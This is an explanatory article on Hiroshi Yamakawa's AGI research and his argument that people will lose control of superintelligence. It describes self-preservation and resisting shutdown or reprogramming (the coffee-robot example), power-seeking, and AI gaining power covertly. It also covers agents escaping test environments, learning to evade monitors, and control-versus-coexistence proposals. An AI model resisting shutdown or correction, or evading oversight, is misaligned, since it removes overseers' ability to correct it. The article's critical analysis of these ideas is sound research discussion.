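# Hiroshi Yamakawa and the Discussion of AGI Safety in Japan

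## Who is Hiroshi Yamakawa, and what do SIG-AGI and WBAI do?

Hiroshi Yamakawa is a Japanese AI researcher who works on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do about as wide a range of intellectual tasks as a person can. Yamakawa chairs the special interest group on AGI (SIG-AGI) of the Japanese Society for Artificial Intelligence (JSAI), a learned society. Yamakawa also chairs the Whole Brain Architecture Initiative (WBAI), a non-profit that promotes open development of AGI modeled on the brain. Yamakawa argues that people will not keep lasting control of AI more intelligent than they are, and should prepare to live with it on good terms.

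In that argument, superintelligence means AI far more capable than people at nearly all intellectual tasks, and alignment means making an AI's goals and behavior fit what people intend or value.

In *汎用人工知能の研究動向* ("Research trends in AGI"), Arakawa, Yamakawa and Ichise (2014) defined AGI as AI designed to acquire many kinds of skill, whereas a "narrow" AI is designed for one task. They doubted that the Turing test could measure this generality, since a machine passes by fooling a person in a text chat. Yamakawa's later writing puts more emphasis on solving unfamiliar problems by recombining existing knowledge.

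### From Fujitsu to the University of Tokyo

Yamakawa reports earning a master's degree in physics and a doctorate in engineering from the University of Tokyo before joining Fujitsu Laboratories in 1992. In 2014 Yamakawa founded an AI laboratory at the internet company Dwango, and was a director there until March 2019. Yamakawa is also a principal researcher at the University of Tokyo's Graduate School of Engineering and has been a director of the AI Alignment Network (ALIGN), a Japanese association for alignment research.

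Yamakawa was also chief editor at JSAI, and used the post to get AGI discussed. *Understanding Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), an interview by the Future of Life Institute, which is concerned with extreme risks from technology, describes a planned series on "Singularity and AI" in JSAI's journal. The singularity is the supposed point at which AI begins to improve itself beyond human reach. Yamakawa wanted specialists to discuss the subject calmly and technically.

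Yamakawa, who now chairs SIG-AGI and WBAI, was interested in AGI before either existed. While still at Fujitsu, Yamakawa belonged to a group that read a 2006 collection of papers on AGI, and from late 2013 a second study group met to discuss whole brain architecture. According to Arakawa and colleagues, Yamakawa's research at the time started from the computational problem of how to pick out what is relevant to a decision without first considering everything. Yamakawa looked to a circuit in the hippocampus that seemed to solve this problem and tried to borrow its mechanism.

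### SIG-AGI

Yamakawa, Ryutaro Ichise of the National Institute of Informatics, and Naoya Arakawa wrote the 2014 paper together, and all three became officers of SIG-AGI the following year. Yamakawa was chair, Ichise was lead manager, and Arakawa was one of two managers. In its founding notice, SIG-AGI (2015) said it was formed because AGI research was gathering pace in Europe and America, deep learning had made a goal that once looked remote seem worth investing in, and Japan needed a body to support the work.

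The group marked its founding with a short symposium in Tokyo on 30 September 2015. The keynote speaker was Ben Goertzel, president of the AGI Society and co-editor of the collection that the reading group had studied. He spoke on embodiment, the question of how much a general intelligence needs a body and whether a simulated body would do as well as a robot.

JSAI sorts its 31 special interest groups into three types. According to JSAI's *Special interest groups* (2016), Type 1 groups cover a specific field of research, Type 2 groups run their own affairs so that they can follow a fast-moving subject, and Type 3 groups have a set goal and a time limit. SIG-AGI is a Type 2 group. It covers AGI's effects on society as well as the technology, so its scope includes Yamakawa's arguments about living with superintelligence.

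The meetings are small. SIG-AGI (2026) held its 32nd, a free afternoon event, on a Tokyo campus and on Zoom on 19 March 2026. An invited speaker from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology talked for 45 minutes about the tension between social norms and truth in language models, and six shorter talks followed, on subjects from job-interview training to the certification of AGI. According to the annual report of JSAI (2026), 34 people attended that day, and 34 attended the meeting in August 2025. The meeting of 1 December 2025 drew 177, but it was part of the joint conference at which many of JSAI's groups meet.

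Speakers' texts appear as "SIG papers" on J-STAGE, Japan's platform for scholarly publications. Yamakawa publishes in this form, so the papers' standing matters here. The listing from JSAI (2025) labels them research or technical reports, and JSAI's note on the archive says that anyone may read them and that authors generally keep the copyright. Neither mentions refereeing. By contrast, JSAI's author guide for its journal, *人工知能学会 論文誌 原稿執筆案内* (2026), sets out a refereeing policy for each kind of paper. Under that guide, a full technical paper should be new, useful and backed by enough evidence to be reliable.

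Judging by the December 2025 papers, SIG-AGI appears to screen submissions lightly, if at all. They include a conventional machine-learning study of automated negotiation and a paper that proposes to discuss a "kami concept" (*kami* are the spirits of Shinto) using a conjecture from harmonic analysis. Yamakawa's paper, on how attempts to control AI might backfire, states that its numbers are provisional and based on three to five historical cases. It seems safest to treat a SIG paper as a working paper and judge it by its reasoning. JSAI later recognizes good work with an award for about 5% of the papers presented across all its groups. One of the winners for the year to March 2026 was a SIG-AGI paper on a model that generates language and action together.

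Yamakawa has not chaired the group continuously. JSAI's report for the fiscal year to March 2024 lists Ichise as chair and Yamakawa as lead manager, the reverse of their roles in 2015. By December 2024, Yamakawa was leading the group again. In the Hokkaido University blog post *SIG-AGI-28 @ SIGAIs 2024* (2024), Rafal Rzepka uses the title of lead manager and calls Yamakawa "the group leader". The March 2026 programme lists both in the same posts.

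An English report of a panel in August 2025 calls Rzepka the chairperson, but the evidence favours Yamakawa. Yamakawa is recorded as chair both before and after the panel, and Rzepka wrote one of those records. The reporter may have mistaken the chair of a session for the chair of the group, since Rzepka's post mentions chairing hybrid sessions single-handed.

### WBAI and the method of copying the brain

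Yamakawa co-founded WBAI in 2015 and later became its chairperson. In the 2017 interview, Yamakawa said WBAI's vision was a world in which AI exists in harmony with humanity, and its mission was to make "human-friendly" AGI a public good through open collaboration. At the time, the average estimate among people involved in WBAI was that human-level AGI would arrive around 2030. The organisation is still active. In *WBAI Incentive Award 2026*, Yamakawa (2026) invited nominations for its annual prize until 31 May 2026. WBAI also overlaps with SIG-AGI, where Yamakawa and Arakawa are both listed under WBAI.

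Yamakawa (2021) argues in *The whole brain architecture approach* that no single theory covers the whole of intelligence, and that there are far too many ways of combining learning mechanisms to try them all. The brain is one combination that works, so the method narrows the search by staying close to the brain's layout. It does not require simulating every neuron, for which neuroscience does not yet have the data.

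Contributors first gather anatomical findings and map them as a graph, with circuits as the nodes and bundles of nerve fibres as the arrows between them. The smallest node is a cluster of neurons of the same type in the same place. Yamakawa chose this middle scale because a map that shows the hippocampus as a single box gives a programmer too little detail to work from, while one that goes down to the chemistry inside a neuron makes the design unmanageable.

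In the next and most original step, the researcher guesses what each part computes. They pick a brain region and the overall job it seems to do, then break that job into smaller functions in as many ways as the wiring allows. They use findings from neuroscience, psychology, evolution and development to rule out the candidates that cannot be right. The result is a diagram of software components, each tied to a circuit.

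Yamakawa's example is the basal ganglia, a group of structures deep in the brain. Here the diagram matches a standard scheme from reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from reward. One part of the striatum corresponds to the component that estimates the value of each action, and the dopamine signal corresponds to the error term, roughly the difference between the expected and actual reward.

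Programmers can then build from the diagram without being neuroscientists. They start with simple rule-based stand-ins for every component and replace these one at a time with components that learn. Programs written for different tasks will often contain components that correspond to the same brain region. The plan is to merge these components so that the system can use what it learns in one task in others, rather than remain a collection of narrow programs. Developers check how closely the software matches the brain by comparing their structure, the behaviour of their parts, their patterns of activity and their overall performance. Yamakawa also suggests disabling a part of the software and comparing the outcome with the effects of a brain injury.

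In 2021 much of this work, including the merging, was still to be done. The first diagram made this way covered how the entorhinal cortex uses an animal's movements to track its position, and a second covered signals between areas of the neocortex. Yamakawa acknowledges that nothing guarantees a diagram matches what the brain really does, and that the anatomical map is a "chimeric" mix of data from humans, other primates and rodents.

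### Would a brain-like AGI be safer?

The parts of the method described so far are meant to reach AGI faster. The safety argument is separate and has changed over time. The Future of Life Institute recorded its simplest version in 2017. Yamakawa thought that an AI modelled on the brain would be easier to give human behaviour and values, and that even a superintelligence would be comparatively easy to communicate with if it thought like a person.

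Yamakawa was more hopeful about control then. The interview describes a future society of enhanced humans and public AIs, too complex for anyone to understand fully, in which people still set the basic direction and everyone gets a proper share of the wealth. Yamakawa also gave a reason for worry, comparing technological progress to moving from a large field of people with bamboo spears to a small room of people with bombs, where any one of them can kill everybody. The people in such a room might watch and trust one another if there were ten of them, but not if there were ten billion.

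That picture is hard to reconcile with WBAI's mission. If AGI is a public good with an open design, anyone who would set off the bomb can use it too. Sharing does address a different danger, that a single company or state will keep the benefits and power for itself, and Yamakawa also worried about a widening gap between those who profit from AI and those who do not. But he did not explain in the interview how to guard against both dangers at once.

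When asked whether Japan sees AI differently, Yamakawa pointed to the belief that *kami* dwell in all things, and to cartoon robots such as Astro Boy who live among people as fellow beings. Yamakawa has also described this outlook as a weakness. In a forum comment, Yamakawa wrote that Japan tends to be passive about extreme risks from AI partly because people expect AI to be cooperative and so underestimate the danger.

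By 2024 Yamakawa had largely given up the hope of steering and saw a new role for brain-like AGI. Yamakawa (2024), in *超知能と人類の架け橋としてのヒト脳型AI* ("Human-brain-like AI as a bridge between superintelligence and humanity"), starts from the premise that people may be unable to control superintelligence. He argues that alignment research has limited reach because it treats superintelligence as a tool. He also argues that a superintelligence might try to preserve itself and might react to its circumstances with something like pain, in which case moral consistency would require people to recognise its dignity. He proposes "mutual alignment", in which people and superintelligence acknowledge each other's standing and adjust to one another.

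A brain-like AGI would help because it could think as a human does, at something near a superintelligence's speed. Yamakawa lists five roles it could play:

- an explainer, which lets other AIs simulate how people think and act
- a messenger, which puts the reasoning of those AIs into terms people can follow
- a preserver of human culture
- a successor, in the sense of a descendant whose flourishing people might welcome
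- an advocate for human survival and welfare among superintelligences

All of this depends on what Yamakawa calls "brain-based interpretability". If each computation corresponds to activity in a known part of the brain, an observer can interpret it in human terms, such as pain or empathy. The first AGI may well come from a project that doesn't model its system on the brain, so WBAI intends to publish its designs as early as possible so that others can use them to convert whatever AGI is built into a brain-based one.

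An observer could read no more of the system than neuroscience can explain, and the 2021 paper acknowledges that researchers have worked out the operating principles of only a few brain regions. For the other regions, a component's label is a hypothesis. Learning makes this worse. Yamakawa notes that trained components often behave differently from what the designer intended, and a system of several such components quickly becomes harder to control. A module labelled "empathy" might come to do something else. Still, named parts and known connections give an inspector somewhere to start, and the comparison with brain injuries could show that a label is wrong.

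The step from understandable to safe is weaker. Human brains produce cruelty and deceit as well as kindness, and none has ever run at many times its normal speed. WBAI's checks compare a system's structure, function, activity and performance with the brain's, so a system could pass them all without caring about anyone. According to the 2024 text, the preserver would need human-like values and a virtual body to carry on human culture, which may be a partial concession that brain structure alone would not be enough.

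Mutual alignment also depends on the superintelligence having some motive to deal with people on good terms, and a third party's resemblance to the human brain does not supply one. If the third party explained people to a superintelligence and helped it predict them, that help would be just as useful to a superintelligence that wanted to manipulate them. If it advocated for people, it would achieve little unless the superintelligence had a reason to listen.

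## Why does Yamakawa not rely on human control of AI?

Yamakawa expects people to lose control of superintelligence sooner or later, and he doubts that they could manage their own destructive technologies even if they kept control of it. These two reasons are in some tension, because the first treats AI as the danger and the second treats it as protection from a danger that people pose to themselves.

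### Can people keep the peace by themselves?

In 2017 Yamakawa was already comparing humanity to a room full of people with bombs. In *Fundamental consideration on future society with speed tolerances* (2018), he added that society has to revise its rules more often as technology accelerates, but people can make only so many collective decisions in a given time. He concluded that people should delegate some rule-making to AI, within limits, and that much would then depend on what the AI's designers told it to value.

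*Peacekeeping Conditions for an Artificial Intelligence Society* (Yamakawa, 2019) gives the fullest version of the argument. Nobody can abolish conflict, so a society in which a few people could do enormous harm has to keep the peace despite it. Institutions such as the United Nations have helped but haven't ended war. Yamakawa suggests that AI could arbitrate if the system runs stably, has some way of intervening, and can act on at least a few values that humanity shares.

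The paper examines only the condition of stability, using a thought experiment in which people have sent a group of AI agents to make another planet habitable. The agents share that goal, but each works in different surroundings and derives its own sub-goals, which begin to conflict. An agent can't easily confirm that the others still share its goal, because messages get lost, agents of different design understand the same goal differently, and checking every sub-goal against all the others takes too much computation. Similar agents therefore form groups, which compete for resources. Yamakawa's remedy is a "distributed goal management system", in which a third agent rules on each dispute and both parties must comply. In an emergency, agents can suspend others or shut them down.

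Yamakawa argues that humans are worse placed than AI agents because of their biology. Death is irreversible, so each person clings to life and to the resources that sustain it. Reproduction requires a population of one's own kind. People also judge each other's intentions by appearance, which encourages them to side with those who look like them. An AI agent is less vulnerable because its software can be copied and restarted.

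However, much of the agents' peace follows from Yamakawa's assumptions. He assumes that they never lie to or betray one another and that they all start with the same goal. He also gives them an arbitrator whose rulings they must obey. Humans who always obeyed an arbitrator would also have few wars. Yamakawa does not explain how an AI would intervene among people who had agreed to none of these conditions.

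Yamakawa later put more weight on population growth. In a 2024 paper on societies of "digital life forms", he argues that lasting peace is hard for life on Earth because it multiplies exponentially. In *Life revolution scenario*, Yamakawa and Matsuo attribute the difficulty of controlling powerful technology to the same exponential growth, and propose that humanity cede its dominant position to a digital society. The claim about exponential growth is doubtful as a description of people today, since birth rates have fallen below replacement level in much of the world. The worry about a few people with very destructive weapons doesn't depend on population growth.

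### The robot that fetches coffee

Yamakawa expects people to lose control of AI, and his reasoning starts from instrumental convergence, the thesis that agents with very different final goals will tend to seek the same means. In a well-known example from Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, someone tells a robot to fetch coffee, which is the only thing its program values. If the robot can reason about consequences, it can work out that it won't bring any coffee if it is switched off. It therefore has a reason to disable its off switch, even though it has no fear of death.

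By the same logic, the robot has a reason to acquire money and tools, which would help it get past obstacles on the way to the coffee. It also has a reason to resist reprogramming, because it won't bring coffee if its owner changes its goal to tea. Almost any other goal would give it the same reasons.

Yamakawa imagines agents on a distant planet. Most of their goals end when they achieve them or give up, but staying in working order and having resources and knowledge are useful for as long as an agent exists. He calls these lasting sub-goals a survival instinct and warns that it can come to dominate the agents' other goals. He thinks the instinct would apply mainly to hardware, though, since a stored program can be restarted.

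The argument shows that the robot has a reason to resist being switched off, but other reasons can outweigh it. Russell proposes building machines that are uncertain about what people want. Such a robot would take its owner's move towards the switch as evidence that it was about to do something unwelcome, and so would have a reason to let itself be switched off. Nobody knows whether that would hold for a superintelligence. Even so, instrumental convergence is a tendency that designers must counter, and it doesn't prove that they will fail. In *Proposing a Vision for the "Necessary Alliance for Intelligence Advancement"*, Yamakawa (2025) likewise describes a risk that advanced AI "could" acquire such sub-goals and escape human control.

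### Three limits of control

Yamakawa is less tentative in his later work on emergent machine ethics, the study of how ethical norms could form through interaction among AIs and people. He holds that human control becomes infeasible once superintelligence arrives, for three reasons.

One reason is that human supervision doesn't scale to more capable AI. Developers train today's models partly on people's ratings of their answers, which works as long as the raters can tell a good answer from a bad one. Yamakawa expects a superintelligence's work to be beyond human understanding. This is probably the most serious of the three reasons. The usual reply is that checking work is often easier than doing it, and that people can use other AIs to help them check. People would then need to know whether they can trust those AIs, but this approach may also keep oversight usable for several more generations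 of models.

Fixed values also go out of date. An AI that held firmly to the moral opinions of 1900 would be dangerous now, and there is no reason to think the opinions of the 2020s will hold up better. This is an argument against locking in an AI's values, which human control needn't do. An AI that accepts correction can change as people change their minds, so to that extent the point supports keeping control.

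Lastly, groups of AIs behave in ways that nobody can predict from the individual members. The 2019 thought experiment shows how this could happen without bad intent, if the AIs' sub-goals diverge. Testing models one at a time will not reveal this difficulty. Still, people govern some things they can't predict in detail, such as traffic and financial markets, by setting rules and stepping in when something goes wrong. It is less clear how well this would work with participants much faster and cleverer than people.

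### How long would an AI need people?

A superintelligence that escaped control would still need electricity, chips and repairs. In a SIG paper of August 2023, Yamakawa examined what an AI would need to survive in the physical world without people. According to JSAI's *The 24th SIG-AGI* (2023), he considered two scenarios, one in which people design an AI for long-term survival and another in which an AI comes to pursue survival by itself. He sorted the technical obstacles into six domains, listed 21 specific challenges, and asked ChatGPT to estimate how difficult each would be. The answers suggested that an AI could need more than 100 years to solve the hardware problems on its own, but far less time with human help.

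Yamakawa calls the result provisional and points out that ChatGPT's knowledge ended in September 2021. A language model's estimates also reflect what people have written, so the exercise is useful for seeing which obstacles people thought hardest, and hardware stood out. But we can't learn from it how quickly something much more capable than those writers would overcome them. The 21 answers also aren't independent opinions, because they all came from one model.

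The general idea that hardware would be slow to improve has better support. Takahashi (2023) argues in *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence* that an AI can't improve its hardware as fast as it can think, because new devices require physical experiments, which can't be run faster than the physical processes involved. Simulating unfamiliar physics in enough detail is generally even slower. The paper is an English version of one first presented at JSAI's 2018 conference.

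Yamakawa (2024) expects superintelligence within a decade, and self-sustaining digital life several decades to a few hundred years after that. If both estimates are roughly right, there would be a long period in which a superintelligence was more capable than people but still depended on them. Wiping out humanity then would be self-defeating, and people would have something to bargain with.

It is less clear how much leverage people would gain from an AI's dependence on them. An AI could need engineers and miners without needing eight billion people, or needing them to be free. It could also pay people for their help or deceive them into giving it. At SIG-AGI's meeting of December 2025, according to JSAI's *The 31st SIG-AGI* (2025), Misaki Inoue proposed that an advanced AI might gain power without openly seizing it, by taking over influential jobs such as teaching and algorithm design. People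 would also depend on AI, and a threat to withdraw cooperation would be hard to carry out if it meant shutting down their own hospitals. One of Takahashi's scenarios is an "ecosystem" of interdependent AIs, none of them dominant, which people can't shut down because they rely on it as they do on the power grid.

### The Boomerang Paradox

At the same meeting, Yamakawa presented the theory that attempts to control AI might backfire, which he calls the Boomerang Paradox of AI Control. It describes four structural dilemmas in the relationship between people and AI, and how that relationship deteriorates.

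Yamakawa's basic idea also appears elsewhere. *Human-controllable AI* (2025) describes a similar "control paradox" and gives three ways it could arise. First, each tool that people add to explain or restrain an AI makes the whole system more complex, until a regulator can no longer judge whether the controls work. Second, AI systems are connected to one another, so a control at one point may do little. Third, controls take time to build, and by the time they are ready, a system that improves itself has advanced further. One could add that penalising an AI whenever a monitor catches it misbehaving may make it better at not getting caught. Yamakawa also thinks that the way people treat AI now may shape how a superintelligence regards them later.

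All of these seem possible, but none shows that adding controls usually reduces control. Brakes, for example, add parts that can fail, but they still make a car easier to stop.

Yamakawa also estimates that control becomes disproportionately harder once a "capability ratio" passes a critical point between 2.0 and 2.5. The ratio presumably divides the AI's capability by that of the people trying to control it, so 2.0 would mean an AI twice as capable as they are. But the abstract gives no unit of capability, and "twice as capable" has no meaning without one. For example, an AI might work a hundred times as fast as a person, make half as many mistakes and be no better at judging character.

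The choice of formula matters too. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) compares the same two quantities by subtraction, as a "capability–control gap":

G(t) = C_AI(t) − C_control(t)

Here C_AI is what AI systems can do at time t, and C_control is the combined ability of developers, governments and technical systems to understand and restrain them. Suppose C_AI is 10 and C_control is 4, and some years later they are 20 and 10. The ratio of C_AI to C_control has fallen from 2.5 to 2.0, which would be an improvement under Yamakawa's theory, but the gap between them has grown from 6 to 10. The paper claims much less for its measure than Yamakawa does. It says a widening gap doesn't by itself show that control is inadequate, and the gap doesn't provide a universal safety threshold.

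The estimate also rests on only three to five historical cases, none of which involved a superintelligence. Locating a threshold requires cases close to it on both sides. If control held in two cases with ratios of 1.5 and 1.9, and failed in three with ratios of 2.6 and above, the threshold could be anywhere between 1.9 and 2.6, or difficulty could rise steadily with no threshold at all. Even if control had failed in all of five independent cases above the threshold, the true failure rate there could be as low as about 55% at the usual 95% confidence level. With three cases, it could be as low as about 37%.

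Yamakawa calls the numbers provisional and accepts that they need empirical validation. It would be fairer to use the theory the way the research group EleutherAI uses its own model. EleutherAI's *Dynamical models of AI governability* warns against reading that model as a forecast of one likely path, and recommends using it to find which uncertainties would change the outcome.

The Japanese abstract, in 人工知能学会's *第31回汎用人工知能研究会* (2025), goes further than the English one by adding that loss of control is structurally irreversible and that the "golden window" for intervening lasts only about one to two years. If the window opened when the paper appeared, the shorter estimate has just run out. The claim of irreversibility is also hard to reconcile with the survival study, since people whom an AI needed for decades might regain some control. Loss of control need not be total, either. *The Loss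 of Control Playbook* (2025) distinguishes deviations that cause limited harm, "bounded" losses that people can contain with difficulty and at great cost, and "strict" losses that are permanent.

Among the paper's five policy recommendations, Yamakawa gives relationship building a weight of 50% and technical control 30%. It isn't clear how anyone could derive these figures from so few cases, but they show that he hasn't given up on control. His stated purpose is to gain time for a transition to approaches such as emergent machine ethics, and he hopes control will help.

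### Does it follow that people should stop relying on control?

Yampolskiy shares Yamakawa's pessimism. His *On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence* (2022) observes that nobody has formally established that superintelligence can be controlled, and argues that advanced AI can't be controlled fully. But partial control can still matter a great deal, as it does for governments, none of which fully controls its army. Yamakawa's three limits show, at most, that present methods won't work for superintelligence. Showing that no method will work would require ruling out methods that nobody has invented yet.

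Recent experience doesn't settle whether humans can control AI. *Who May Command?* (Nguyen, 2026) recounts public disclosures in late July 2026 that AI agents had left their test environments and reached the systems of outside organisations. These agents were far from superintelligent, so the episode gives little confidence that developers could contain more capable ones later. Yet the immediate causes appear to have been failures of configuration and containment, which are the kind of problem engineers can fix, so the episode doesn't prove that containment can't work.

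People could also delay building a superintelligence until they can control it, although WBAI was set up to bring about AGI. Yamakawa has reason to doubt that delay would work, because nations and companies compete for supremacy in AI and distrust one another. In one of Takahashi's scenarios, however, international treaties hold back AI development before any system can dominate. Such treaties might fail, but that is a political judgement that neither instrumental convergence nor the three limits supports.

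Yamakawa's hardest problem is that living alongside a superintelligence may require much the same thing as controlling one. A commenter on *The Intelligence Symbiosis Manifesto*, a statement Yamakawa published in 2025, objected that equal coexistence would depend on solving the alignment or control problem, because otherwise the superintelligence would eventually do something catastrophic. Another reader replied that the manifesto implies spending more on that problem and doesn't require the coexistence to be equal. The objection is stronger against the peacekeeping AI that Yamakawa proposed in 2019. People could safely let that AI arbitrate their wars only if it kept the goals they had given it, and Yamakawa's case against control consists largely of reasons why an AI might not keep them.

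## What does Yamakawa propose instead of control?

Yamakawa wants to influence the values a superintelligence develops for itself, so that it treats people well even when they can no longer force it to. Since early 2024 he has set out this idea in a series of proposals, most of which keep some human control while that remains possible.

### Could a superintelligence come to care about everyone?

In *Possibility of Superintelligence possessing Universal Altruism*, Yamakawa (2024) hopes for a superintelligence with "universal altruism", which would care about all sentient beings, including humans, whether or not they were useful to it. It might develop this concern because it had to survive within a society, or by exploring values for itself. Yamakawa concludes that the prospect is realistic and promising.

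Yamakawa himself raises the main objection, the orthogonality thesis. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) argues that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal, meaning one that an agent pursues for its own sake. He uses "intelligence" to mean skill at predicting, planning and choosing means, which is useful whatever the goal. A superintelligence could devote itself to counting the grains of sand on an island. Even if objective moral truths exist, an agent could be superb at planning and still lack whatever it takes to grasp them.

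The thesis is about what is possible, so it allows for both kind and indifferent superintelligences. But it means Yamakawa can't assume that a superintelligence will be kind just because it is intelligent, so he has to explain what would make it kind.

Living in a society could produce good behavior, since cooperation helps with many goals, but universal altruism requires more than that. JoshuaFox (2012), in *Benevolence*, an entry in the LessWrong forum's wiki, distinguishes benevolence as a final value from benevolence as a means to other ends. For example, a shopkeeper who is honest only because customers talk to each other may still cheat a tourist.

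Bostrom describes one way that keeping commitments could turn from a means into an end. If potential partners can inspect an agent's goals, they may refuse to deal with one that would break its word whenever that benefited it. The agent then has a reason to rewrite itself to value keeping its commitments for its own sake. This is probably the best support for Yamakawa's first route, but it makes the agent only as good as its partners demand and can check. AIs could probably inspect one another much better than people could inspect any of them, so they might form a society in which they are scrupulously honest with each other but indifferent to people.

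The second route is hard to start because an agent usually has a reason to protect its final goals from change, as Bostrom also points out. The coffee robot, for example, would resist being reprogrammed to fetch tea. Something would first have to make the superintelligence want to explore values.

### What a curious AI might do

In *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment* (2025), Hayashi and Takahashi, two of Yamakawa's colleagues at ALIGN, give another reason to worry about advanced AI. They study AIXI, a mathematical ideal of an intelligent agent that no real computer could run. AIXI considers every world that a computer could simulate, weighs each by how well it fits experience so far, and takes the action with the highest expected reward. A variant called Self-AIXI learns to predict its own actions instead of searching through every possible future.

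Hayashi and Takahashi connect this agent to "empowerment", which measures how much an agent's choices affect what happens next. A prisoner in a cell has little empowerment, and someone with a car and a full bank account has a good deal more. In simplified form, the connection is:

V = E − D

E is the agent's empowerment, and D is the distance between its current policy and the best one. V is "variational empowerment", an approximation to E. As the agent learns, D shrinks to zero and V rises. Hayashi and Takahashi conclude that an ideal agent will seek power out of curiosity, as well as for the rewards power brings. If two regions offered the same immediate reward, it would prefer the one that gave it more options.

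According to the abstract in JSAI's *The 29th SIG-AGI* (2025), even an AI scientist whose only goal is to find the truth might gather authority or resources to run more experiments.

The equation itself seems to prove less than this, because E could still be small when D reaches zero and V has caught up with E. To show that the agent moves to places where E is large, Hayashi and Takahashi rely on a less formal argument about the value of keeping options open. They also assume unlimited computing power and report no experiments. Still, the conclusion is plausible, since curious physicists do want bigger accelerators. An AI that explored values out of similar curiosity might take control of much of the world before it concluded that it should care about the people in it.

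### Post-Singularity Symbiosis

In *Toward the Post-Singularity Symbiosis Research* (August 2024), Yamakawa, Hayashi and Okamoto proposed a research field called Post-Singularity Symbiosis (PSS). It studies how people could live well alongside a superintelligence they can't control, and how to make that outcome more likely.

The English-language essay *Proposing the Post-Singularity Symbiotic Researches* sets out three premises. Superintelligence will very probably arrive and will be beyond human control. Any superintelligence that lasts will want to maintain its software and the hardware that runs it. People should therefore adapt, while keeping as many of their present values as they can.

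Yamakawa presents PSS as a precaution. He allows that superintelligence may be more than a century away, that humanity may decide to halt its development, or that someone may find a way to control it. This position is easier to defend than his later claim that control will become infeasible, because it can be sensible to prepare for something that will probably never happen.

The agenda has three areas:

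- **Analysis** of how a superintelligence would think and what it would want. Researchers would simulate societies of AIs to see which values develop. They would also estimate what people are worth to a superintelligence, and at what stage it would no longer need them.
- **Guidance**, which means influencing it for the better. This includes encouraging universal altruism, managing the period before the superintelligence becomes stable, and using brain-like AGI as a go-between.
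- **Human enhancement**, which is mostly about social adaptation. People would need to find purpose without work, pass on their cultures, and build decentralized institutions that could survive an AI's failures.

Some of these ideas conflict with each other. As a form of guidance, Yamakawa suggests that people might develop ways to attack a superintelligence, such as switches that set off an electromagnetic pulse, or deceive it into thinking they have kill switches. He says the aim is to make the superintelligence more robust by testing it, but warns that such measures could destroy trust. Another problem is that he described the bluff on a public forum, where a superintelligence could read about it.

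### NAIA and the wager on benevolence

By March 2025 Yamakawa had a more definite plan. In *Proposing human survival strategy based on the NAIA vision*, he notes that AI's dependence on people gives it a selfish reason to keep them safe, but only until it can look after itself. After that, he relies on the "benevolent convergence hypothesis", the idea that some advanced AIs may come to hold benevolent values under certain conditions. He acknowledges that this hypothesis is unproven.

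Yamakawa pictures the chance that AI will preserve humanity as the product of two motives. Self-interest weakens over time, while ethics may grow stronger. People are in most danger if the first motive fades before the second has developed, so he wants to speed up the growth of ethics and get humanity safely through the gap. He proposes four strategies:

- help AI to develop a cooperative ethics of its own
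- combine moderate alignment with several layers of monitoring and control
- keep human society stable, partly because AI's infrastructure depends on it
- establish the Necessary Alliance for Intelligence Advancement (NAIA), a global liaison body between people and AI

The second strategy keeps a good deal of control. Some rules, such as a ban on large-scale harm, would be non-negotiable, and the AI could develop its own ethics within them. Yamakawa wants the controls to be moderate because restrictions that block an AI's goals give it a reason to get around them.

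NAIA would have advanced AIs as special advisers. It would operate a "dynamic adaptive risk gate", which adjusts an AI's permissions in response to continuous audits and can include a kill switch. It would also estimate the risk that AIs will turn against people. Yamakawa wants AIs to trust NAIA more than any other human organization, even though it might switch them off.

The case for making all this effort is a wager. If AI could never become benevolent, Yamakawa reasons, human efforts would be futile, so people should act on the possibility that it can. Three cases illustrate what is right and wrong with this. AI might become benevolent whatever people do, it might never become benevolent, or it might do so only if people prepare. Preparation makes a difference only in the third case. (A world in which AI eventually becomes benevolent by itself, but people must work to survive until then,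 would also reward effort.)

Suppose, for illustration, that the chances of the three cases are 30%, 69% and 1%. Successful preparation would raise the chance of benevolent AI from 30% to 31%. That increase could be well worth having when everyone's life is at stake. But the wager doesn't make the third case more likely than 1%, and it gives no reason to expect success.

It also leaves out the worlds in which AI never becomes benevolent but people could control it, or agree not to build it, if they tried hard enough. If those worlds make up 5 of the 69 percentage points, work on control could save humanity in more cases than work on benevolence. To choose between the two, people need to know how likely each is to succeed and what resources it would take. Yamakawa's four strategies sensibly include both.

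### The manifesto and its four pillars

On 13 June 2025 Yamakawa invited the public to sign *The Intelligence Symbiosis Manifesto*, which is a single sentence. According to the manifesto, humanity's best hope is for humans, AIs and other intelligences to "live in symbiosis and flourish together", looking after one another and preventing catastrophes. It doesn't specify how to do this, but Yamakawa explained his plan in a Tokyo talk the following month. Intelligence Symbiosis Chapter's *The 1st Intelligence Symbiosis Dialogue Report* lists the plan's four pillars as emergent machine ethics, an AI immune system, a mutual benefit treaty and resilient human organizations.

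The AI immune system is a distributed network in which AIs detect others that behave harmfully, then isolate them or shut them down. Yamakawa is particularly concerned about an "agent chain reaction", in which AIs set one another off in unforeseen ways. According to Intelligence Symbiosis Chapter's *The 2nd Intelligence Symbiosis Dialogue Report*, Kazuya Saginawa, who runs the data-science company bitgrit, compared this to a pandemic. One AI could pass on misinformation without malice, and it might spread too fast for people to intervene. The panel wanted the immune system to have simple reflexes, such as a shutdown within ten seconds if it detected abnormal use of computing resources.

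Such reflexes seem useful and fairly easy to specify. Deciding which AIs are misbehaving is harder when the dispute is about ethics. Yamakawa answered that disagreements about facts should settle as evidence accumulates, while disagreements about values call for higher-level rules that let different value systems coexist. But the immune system must either shut an AI down or leave it running, and the principle of coexistence doesn't provide a way to choose between them.

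A system that looks for deviant AIs could also fail if most AIs drifted toward a harmful goal together, because the well-behaved ones would then be the deviants. Hayashi told the same meeting about simulations in which language models with opposing opinions tended to neutralize each other's views. If AIs that talk to each other come to agree, the immune system may have fewer independent judges than it appears to.

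The mutual benefit treaty would be an international framework for joint defense by humans and AIs, and would put the ethics and the immune system into practice worldwide. The resilient human organizations would be decentralized groups that AIs trust, and would help lead a transition from human-led to collaborative and then to AI-led governance.

The manifesto's sentence doesn't mention that last stage, and someone could support flourishing alongside AIs without wanting them to govern. NAIA's risk gate might help people judge whether AIs were ready for the collaborative stage. It would help less after the final handover, because the auditors would answer to the AIs. From then on, people would depend on the AIs' ethics or on having something the AIs wanted.

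### What can people offer AI?

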